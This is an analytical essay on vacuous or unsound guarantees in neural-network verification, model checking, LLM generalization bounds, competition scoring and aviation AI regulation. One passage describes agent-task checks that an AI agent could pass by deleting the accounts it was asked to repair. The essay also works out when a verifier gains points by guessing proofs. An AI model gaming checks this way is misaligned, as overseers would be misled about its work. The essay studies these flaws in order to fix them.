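These bounds do not imply that a model is safe. A loss of 14.3 bits means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 20,000 on average (geometric mean), compared with 1 in 32,000 for random guessing from Llama 2's vocabulary. The bound therefore does not rule out a model that writes gibberish.

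A much tighter bound would not establish safety either, because the loss measures how well a model predicts text. A model that learned to reproduce instructions for making a weapon would have a low loss on them. Guo uses "safe" to mean only that the model generalizes, but a developer who reads the rule before a release could easily take the word to mean more.

Whether a bound is vacuous also depends on what counts as a data point. All three models pass if each token is a data point, but fail if each document is. The threshold is slightly too high. Guo divides by 10.8 nats, which is right for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but Llama 2 has 32,000, which gives about 10.4. Random guessing therefore scores about 0.96 on the thesis's scale instead of 1. The 7B model still passes, but by half the apparent margin.

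Other figures in the thesis are hard to reconcile. The table lists a training loss of 0.847 for the 7B model, which would be 13.2 bits per token, while Lotfi and colleagues measured 4.35 bits for an ordinary model a fiftieth of the size. The table may mix two units, and if the bounds are in nats, 1 is not the trivial value. In a worked example with 8.4 million adapter parameters and 2,000 documents, Guo puts the bound's main term at about 0.18. The formula takes the square root of the ratio of parameters to documents, which is about 65. It omits constant factors, but they would have to shrink the result about 360-fold to give 0.18.

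The token-level figures support the much weaker claim that, with high probability, the 7B model's average loss on text from the same source is at most 14.3 bits per token, compared with 15.0 for random guessing.

### A paper that labels its own bounds vacuous

A physics paper, *Captured weight and boundary leakage bound the error of sample-based spectral functions* (Bonilla Vargas, 2026), handles the same problem much better. A quantum computer can sample a material's most important electron configurations, and an ordinary computer can then use only those to calculate the material's *spectral function*, which describes how it responds at each energy. The paper proves a limit on the error from leaving out the other configurations. The trivial limit on the relative error is 1 + w, where w is the share of the signal that the sample captures, so for a good sample it is just under 2, or 200%.

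The theorem takes the smaller of the trivial limit and a computed one, so its final value can never look vacuous. The paper therefore reports the computed limit separately, as a multiple of the trivial one. It also shows that the certificate becomes informative exactly when leakage divided by the energy resolution falls below a threshold, which depends only on w and equals 1 when w is 1. In a system with 731,808 configurations, the measured ratio was 4.24, above the threshold of 0.96.

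The next table covers the five systems whose spectral functions the paper calculated. Each range runs from the coarsest of four resolutions to the finest.

| Configurations in the system | Share used | Computed limit ÷ trivial limit | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 82% | 1.66–4.54 | 4.77% |
| 3,920 | 56% | 2.17–5.65 | 4.78% |
| 52,920 | 36% | 2.52–6.50 | 4.84% |
| 731,808 | 17% | 3.00–8.04 | 4.85% |
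| 10,306,296 | 8% | 3.26–8.61 | 4.63% |

All 20 values are above 1, and Bonilla Vargas calls the results "uncertified". The calculations were accurate to within 5%, but the theorem could not guarantee that accuracy. The certificate also gets worse for larger systems, where physicists would most want it.

The paper then shows how much more data an informative certificate would need. In the system with 731,808 configurations, using 60% of them limits the error to 72%, and using 70% limits it to 22% at the coarsest resolution. The published calculation used 17% of the configurations. In another case, which used 85% of the configurations, the paper reports that the bound is tighter than the trivial limit but still 350 to 900 times the true error. It attributes most of the looseness to two steps in the proof, and reports that a simple fitted formula with no proof behind it usually tracks the error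 better. The certificate also requires the exact ground state, so it is mainly useful for testing the method on systems small enough to solve exactly.

### When the specification demands nothing

In the cases so far, the property was meaningful but the bound was loose. Since the 1990s, hardware verification engineers have dealt with the opposite defect, an exact proof of an empty specification. They use *model checking*, in which a program explores every state a design can reach to check whether the design meets a specification.

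A typical specification is "every request is answered". If a wiring mistake prevents requests from ever arriving, the specification is true because no request goes unanswered. The model checker reports a pass, and the engineers may never notice the mistake.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published an automatic test for vacuity in 1997. The tool replaces part of the specification with something impossible, then checks the altered specification. For example, "every request is answered" becomes "every request is followed by an impossible event".

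| System | Original specification | Altered specification | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests arrive and all get answers | True | False | A real pass |
| No request ever arrives | True | True | A vacuous pass |
| Requests arrive and one gets no answer | False | False | A real fault |

The IBM group reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. The figure is based on several years of experience at one laboratory and does not cover later runs, when engineers had fixed the early mistakes. It is still high enough to justify checking every pass.

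The first algorithm handled only a restricted class of specifications. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to richer ones and examined each part of a formula separately. In their definition, a specification passes vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe such a specification as one that could be made stricter and still hold. They say vacuous passes "often" signal a problem, which is more cautious than IBM's "always". For example, "every request is answered or cancelled" passes vacuously in a system that answers every request and never cancels one. The cancel button may be faulty, or the engineers may have allowed for something that never happens.

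Some specifications are vacuous in every possible system. *A framework for inherent vacuity* shows that these are the ones that can be simplified without changing their meaning. This helps engineers who write a specification before they have a system to test it against.

The same idea works for programs. Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Certora's *Common Pitfalls* describes an optional check that tries to prove each rule twice. The second time, the tool replaces everything the rule is meant to establish with the statement "false", so the proof should fail. If it succeeds, the rule's assumptions contradict each other or the program always stops early. Either way, no execution reaches the end of the rule, and the first proof is meaningless.

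Passing this check shows only that at least one input reaches the statements to be proved, and Certora's *Checking Specifications* warns that this is not a good measure of coverage. A rule about bank transfers could pass even if it covered only transfers of zero. The guide recommends *mutation testing*, in which engineers deliberately add faults to the program and see whether the specification catches them.

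### A theorem about something that did not exist

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a vacuous theorem in their own work. Their software logs every check on an AI agent's work. Each entry was supposed to contain a fingerprint of the previous one, and they proved that this would let anyone detect a later change. But the software never wrote the fingerprints, so the theorem was about a chain of entries that no released program produced. Nobody noticed through four releases. They call the theorem "correct and vacuous". It resembles the proof that every request is answered, except that the missing fingerprints were supposed to be part of the product.

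The checks themselves had the same defect. In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The instructions forbade this, but the check did not enforce them. Another check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to law reports on its own reference list, so it missed invented cases cited to any other series.

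In a catalogue of 69 tasks, 47 checks could pass when the thing they were meant to examine was missing. All had passed review, which is understandable because every line of the accounting check is correct. The remedy is to require first that the object exists and contains at least a minimum amount.

After the repairs, none of 171 ruined files passed the checks. The researchers then kept the same checks but damaged files in a new way, removing the content and keeping the structure. Of 60 files ruined this way, 14 (23%) passed, including some legal documents with all the right headings and no text beneath them. The earlier result showed only that the checks could catch the kinds of damage that had guided the repairs.

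### Specifications for AI-written proofs

AI makes empty specifications a more pressing problem because it makes proofs easier to produce. *Pre-QED* (2026) reports that seL4, a small verified operating-system kernel, took about two person-years to write and twenty to verify. People who put that much work into a proof get to know its specification well. If AI can write thousands of proofs, far fewer people will read each one. Success rates like the 82% that Tegmark reported for the language Dafny are therefore only as meaningful as the specifications behind them. For example, if a specification only requires a sorting program to return "a list in increasing order", a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also require the program to return the same items it received.

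A second AI model that reads the specification may not notice such a gap. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems translate mathematical statements from textbooks into a form that a computer can check. One statement concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A translation of the formal version back into ordinary language was judged faithful to the original. But the formal version's assumptions contradicted each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof established nothing. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it did not depend on the conclusion. This single case doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and it involves a theorem rather than a program, but the same test would work for both.

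Generating the specification automatically is another defence. *Pre-QED* describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which language models write proofs about real open-source software. The project starts from a *fuzz test*, a small program that feeds a library many unusual inputs to make it crash. A tool combines the compiled test with formal descriptions of the processor and Linux to produce a specification that amounts to "this test always passes". Nobody writes any of the specification by hand, so neither a person nor an AI model can weaken its wording.

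The weak point is then the fuzz test, because the proof covers only the functions the test calls. If the test calls nothing, the proof is vacuous. *Pre-QED* therefore proposes larger tests that represent every legal way to use a library, and has released a set of them as open challenges.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, must decide what evidence is sufficient for machine learning. Its guidance papers set objectives before there were agreed practical ways to meet all of them. EASA therefore managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the final report, lists "generalisation guarantee" as one of three main topics, alongside how well the data represent real operations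 and how robust the models are.

In a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask, among other things, how the applicant has verified that a model performs at "an appropriate level" and meets generalization and robustness properties. EASA gives no number for that level, but asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. By that standard, a generalization bound has to be useful as well as non-vacuous.

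A safety case also has to address inputs unlike those the network was trained on. EASA's report *CoDANN II*, written with the Swiss company Daedalean, examines a system that detects other aircraft and monitors for such inputs in flight.

EASA published its latest formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but the September conference paper does not mention one. In June 2026 EASA also published new draft guidance, which is not a rule, covering reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. It took comments on the draft until 12 August.

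The conference paper also says that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This is a sensible way to avoid analysing a large network, and it resembles the use of gatekeepers in guaranteed safe AI. But safety then depends on the verification, so a regulator would have to make sure that the check can reject bad outputs, unlike the one that accepted an empty ledger.

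## Whether soundness is traded away without saying so

A vacuous guarantee is at least true, but some verifiers whose developers call them sound have certified false claims. This raises the question of whether the field gives up soundness without admitting it. In cases of declared unsoundness, developers say openly that a tool can be wrong, as Coverity's did, or define "guarantee" broadly enough to include estimates, as Dalrymple and colleagues do. In cases of plain error, developers believe that a tool is sound but have made a mistake. The charge of giving up soundness quietly fits only undisclosed limits, where specialists know that a guarantee fails under certain conditions but the published claim leaves those conditions out.

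### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and outputs as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If the computer then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0 instead of 1. Double precision gives 1, and so does single precision if the subtraction comes first.

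Jia and Rinard tested whether errors like this can falsify a proof in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. For each network, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified as robust and darkened them until the certificate only just held. They then looked for permitted changes to these images that altered the network's answer under five ways of running it in PyTorch, a standard software library.

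| How PyTorch ran the network | False certificates, MNIST (of 32) | False certificates, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 certificates, 82 were false. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounts for 32 of the false ones.

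Rounding error is textbook knowledge, but Jia and Rinard write that earlier research on verifying networks rarely discussed it. Some solvers can model floating-point or real arithmetic exactly, but the network verifiers built on them traded soundness for speed by using inexact arithmetic. A few other verifiers did allow for rounding.

### A correct proof about a different network

*No Soundness in the Real World* calls a verifier *theoretically sound* if its limits contain the output that the network would produce with exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they contain every output that the network can produce on the machines that run it. A verifier can account for all of its own rounding errors and still be only theoretically sound.

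The paper tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on altered versions of an MNIST network. Each version behaved normally under some kinds of arithmetic and gave wrong answers under others. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in single precision but 0.11% in double precision.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Configurations that missed them |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 of 10 |
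| Order of additions, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

None of the eight computing environments in the study triggered the hardest version, so that row shows a gap in the proofs but not an observed failure. The other three versions went wrong in at least one environment.

Two of the verifiers, DeepPoly and DeepZ, were claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic. The claims are correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but a buyer would probably assume they also cover the deployed product. This limit is also undisclosed, though it is subtler than ignoring rounding altogether.

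Covering every machine is difficult because the order of additions can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. The paper proves that limits computed for one order may not contain the results from another. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce the lowest total, and the paper conjectures that finding the worst order is NP-hard. But if the machine always uses the same known order and precision, interval propagation in that order is practically sound.

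### False proofs that nobody could contradict

Anyone can check a counterexample that a verifier reports by running the network on it. The usual way to check a reported proof is to see whether another tool can find a counterexample, but on hard problems every tool may fail to find one even if one exists.

At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a vision-transformer benchmark. No other entrant found a counterexample, so the result went unchallenged. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result was later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

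To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at points chosen in advance and right answers almost everywhere nearby. They kept the 206 points that strong attacks could not find. A verifier that claims a proof for any of these cases must be wrong.

| Verifier | False proofs | Cases it could attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
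| Alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

PyRAT's score of zero is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because a verifier that never proves anything would also score zero. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the instances without a planted counterexample, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 45% when splitting on neurons.

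All the false proofs from alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a fault in auto_LiRPA, a library both tools use. The library treated the windows of an averaging layer as always side by side, so it computed wrong limits, without a warning, when they weren't. Its developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases. Agreement between two verifiers may therefore be weak evidence, because they can share code. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect its connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

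These were plain errors, and nobody hid them. Huan Zhang, who co-leads the alpha-beta-CROWN team, co-wrote the paper that exposed the verifier's fault.

The 2023 pattern recurred in 2026. ACT reported 200 proofs on the vision-transformer benchmark, compared with 123 for the next-best tool, and again nobody found a counterexample. ACT may simply have a better method for these networks, but the organisers had no way to check. They penalised ACT ten times on two other benchmarks.

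### A limit approached from the wrong side

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several faults in a certifier that Leino and others had built for Lipschitz-constrained networks. On a network altered to expose one of these faults, the certifier certified 98.42% of test images as correctly classified and robust to changes up to a distance of 1.58. Attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images, so the true figure was at most about 13%.

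The certifier also approved any answer in which all classes had equal scores, although a tie is the least stable answer possible. Tobler and colleagues reported both mistakes to the developers. A third fault came from rounding, which could turn a very small Lipschitz constant into 0, implying that the output never changes.

The method was also flawed because a certificate needs an upper limit on how far each layer can stretch a distance, and the certifier estimated this limit with *power iteration*, which approaches the true value from below. For example, suppose a layer doubles distances in one direction and leaves them unchanged in another, so the correct value is 2. For this layer, the table compares power iteration, starting halfway between the two directions, with *Gram iteration*, a newer method that approaches the true value from above.

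| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If the certifier stopped at 1.58, it would overstate the certified radius by about 26%. Gram iteration would understate the radius, which is safe. The direction of the error follows from the formula, so the overstatement is closer to an undisclosed limitation than to a mistake. But Tobler and colleagues call it surprising, which suggests that many users had not noticed it.

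The old certifier and a formally verified replacement gave similar results in ordinary use. On an unaltered MNIST network trained with the robustness method of Leino and others, the old certifier approved 95.76% of test images and the replacement approved 95.74%.

### What the competition rewards

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct verdict, nothing for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong one. Suppose a tool has confidence p that a property holds. If the organisers always detected wrong verdicts, claiming a proof would be worth

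10p − 150(1 − p) points on average,

which is positive when p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. A tool designed only to maximise its score would therefore claim a proof at 94% confidence, and about one in 17 claims made at that level would be false.

The organisers can't always detect a false proof, though. If they detect one with probability q, the average becomes 10 − 160q(1 − p), since an undetected false proof gets the full 10 points.

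| Chance of exposing a false proof | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93.75% |
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 6.25% or less | 0% |

The penalty is therefore weakest on the hardest benchmarks, where nobody can find counterexamples. A tool's score on a benchmark also cannot fall below zero, so a tool that would otherwise score zero there loses no points by guessing.

Penalties can still lower a tool's ranking. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct verdicts on the safeNLP benchmark but incurred 86 penalties, so its score there was zero. Without those penalties, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth. There is no evidence that any team set its tool to guess for points, and Vibecheck came second with no penalties.

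Some entrants submit verdicts that they don't claim are proofs. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if none it finds violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026, the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 of them and listed them in the same column as other tools' proofs. NNV's entry also includes a method that offers only probabilistic guarantees. Both teams declare this in their tool descriptions, but a reader who looks only at the results tables would miss it.

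### When opposite verdicts both score

Rounding makes it hard to tell which verdicts are wrong. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so a violation on one machine might not be a violation on another. For 2025 they published two sets of results, one with no numerical tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of a violation.

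| Competition | Wrong results | From the worst tool | From all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, no tolerance | 62 | 55 (SobolBox) | 7 |
| 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 495 | 437 (SobolBox) | 58 |
| 2026 | 1,135 | 955 (Agate) | 180 |

These counts include both false proofs and cases where a tool reported a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, which is an error but not a false safety claim. Excluding Agate, wrong results made up about 0.7% of the scored verdicts in 2026. The true error rate could be higher, because a proof counts as correct unless somebody refutes it.

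A tolerance can also make two contradictory verdicts look correct. Suppose a specification requires an output below 1, and the highest possible output is 0.99995. One verifier correctly proves the property. Another submits an input that produces 0.99995 and calls it a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.0001, that input counts as a violation, so both tools could be right under the rules.

Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for 2026 meant to remove this contradiction. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the specification exactly, any tool that reported a proof gets the penalty. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the input still earns full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that reported a proof.

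In the example, the correct proof is now safe from a penalty, but both tools still earn 10 points for opposite verdicts. The organisers' run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a borderline case could come out differently with other software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which earlier competitions had handled less carefully, and call the rule a compromise.

### Statistics and control

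Statistical guarantees can fail in similar ways. Suppose a team calculates 20 different 95% bounds and reports the lowest. If the bounds fail independently, the chance that at least one is false is about 64%. The team can correct for this by calculating each bound at 99.75% confidence. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the correction raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.1% to 0.2%, so the team has little excuse for omitting it.

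If Bazinet and colleagues are right, the original partition-based generalization bound has a fault of this kind, which would be a plain error. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos criticised a different problem, tuning on test sets, which inflates published averages but doesn't make any certificate false.

A claim can also leave out sampling error. Cohen and colleagues state this error for their smoothing certificates, but Cheng and colleagues' certificate for language models is labeled "deterministic", which hides it.

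Moore's interval arithmetic is a standard protection against rounding errors in reachability analysis. The 2026 VNN-COMP description of CORA, which competes in both the reachability and network-verification competitions, does not mention rounding. This omission is not evidence that any of CORA's proofs are false. Double-precision rounding errors are around one part in 10^16 per operation, far smaller than the looseness in most reachable sets. They would matter mainly if the set came very close to the unsafe region or the system greatly magnified small errors.

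### Whether tiny errors matter

Developers can reasonably argue that rounding errors are too small to matter unless someone exploits them. Jia and Rinard's results partly support this. They had to choose images on the edge of robustness, and the largest score difference their search overcame was 0.00032. If a network's safety depends on a margin that small, an engineer would want to improve the network anyway.

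Looseness also gives some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because it was too loose to certify borderline cases in which rounding could change the answer. MIPVerify certified all the darkened images. Tighter proofs leave less slack to absorb arithmetic errors, so handling rounding properly matters most in the most precise verifiers.

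The argument fails when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, so a company that uses a verifier to screen outside models can't assume that rounding errors will stay small. Jia and Rinard also defeated CROWN with a network designed for the purpose, and the altered networks in *No Soundness in the Real World* went from almost always right to almost always wrong. The argument doesn't cover programming mistakes either, since their effect can be as large as the gap between 98% and 13%.

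### Remedies and their cost

The least demanding protection against rounding errors is *outward rounding*, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The limits become slightly looser, and some incomplete verifiers already work this way. But the proof still depends on how the network runs, and it may no longer hold if an engineer later switches to the Winograd method or a lower-precision chip. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover.

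Engineers can instead change the network so that every machine produces the same output. Suppose every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and no machine is off by more than 0.001. Rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 then gives the same answer on every machine. However, the network has to work with coarser numbers, and researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

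Another option is to prove that the certifier's code is correct, as Tobler and colleagues did in Dafny, using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. They cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Certifying an answer takes about 8 milliseconds once the Lipschitz limits have been computed, but computing them took 20 minutes for a network that classifies clothing and hours for one that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

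The verified certifier's larger limitation is that it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added at each layer). On CIFAR-10, it certified 36.0% of test images as both correctly classified and robust to changes within a distance of 0.141. The best unverified result at that distance was 78.1%, from a more advanced type of network. The proof also assumes a few standard mathematical facts. It treats the network's outputs as exact numbers, so it doesn't account for differences between the exact network and the one in use.

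*Checkable proofs* would remove the need to trust a large verifier. The verifier would write out its reasoning, and a much smaller program would check each step. This takes more work than checking a counterexample, which is a single input, because a proof must justify every branch the search closed, and there may be a million of them. The checker must also handle arithmetic correctly, or it will repeat the verifier's mistakes. Several groups have built verifiers that produce such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

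Tests with known answers require far fewer resources. The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench instances and 100 networks built from logic puzzles whose answers the benchmark's creator knew in advance. The organisers had not yet based scoring on known answers, but they plan to explore doing so. This would raise the chance of exposing a false proof, so a team would need to be more confident in a proof before claiming it improved its expected score. Passing these tests would still not prove that a verifier is sound.

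### Whether "quietly" is fair

The charge has some merit for floating-point arithmetic. Developers used inexact arithmetic for speed, and many claims of soundness omitted the risk, although specialists knew about it. Disclosure is still incomplete. Of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report, only PyRAT's includes a claim of floating-point soundness. That claim was unrestricted in the 2025 description, but in 2026 it covers only ordinary processors and excludes graphics cards. The other descriptions are short, so those tools' developers may discuss floating-point soundness in their papers.

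Most of the other evidence doesn't support the charge that soundness is traded away silently. The bugs in auto_LiRPA and Leino's certifier were mistakes, and researchers published them. The descriptions of SobolBox and NNV state their limits openly, although the results tables omit those limits.

None of this shows how common undisclosed limits are. Jia and Rinard's remark that earlier work rarely discussed rounding is a judgement from reading the literature, not a count. Measuring the problem would take a survey comparing the claims in papers with what their software guarantees. Until someone does that, it is fairer to call the arithmetic problem "often unstated" than "concealed", and neither description fits the field as a whole.
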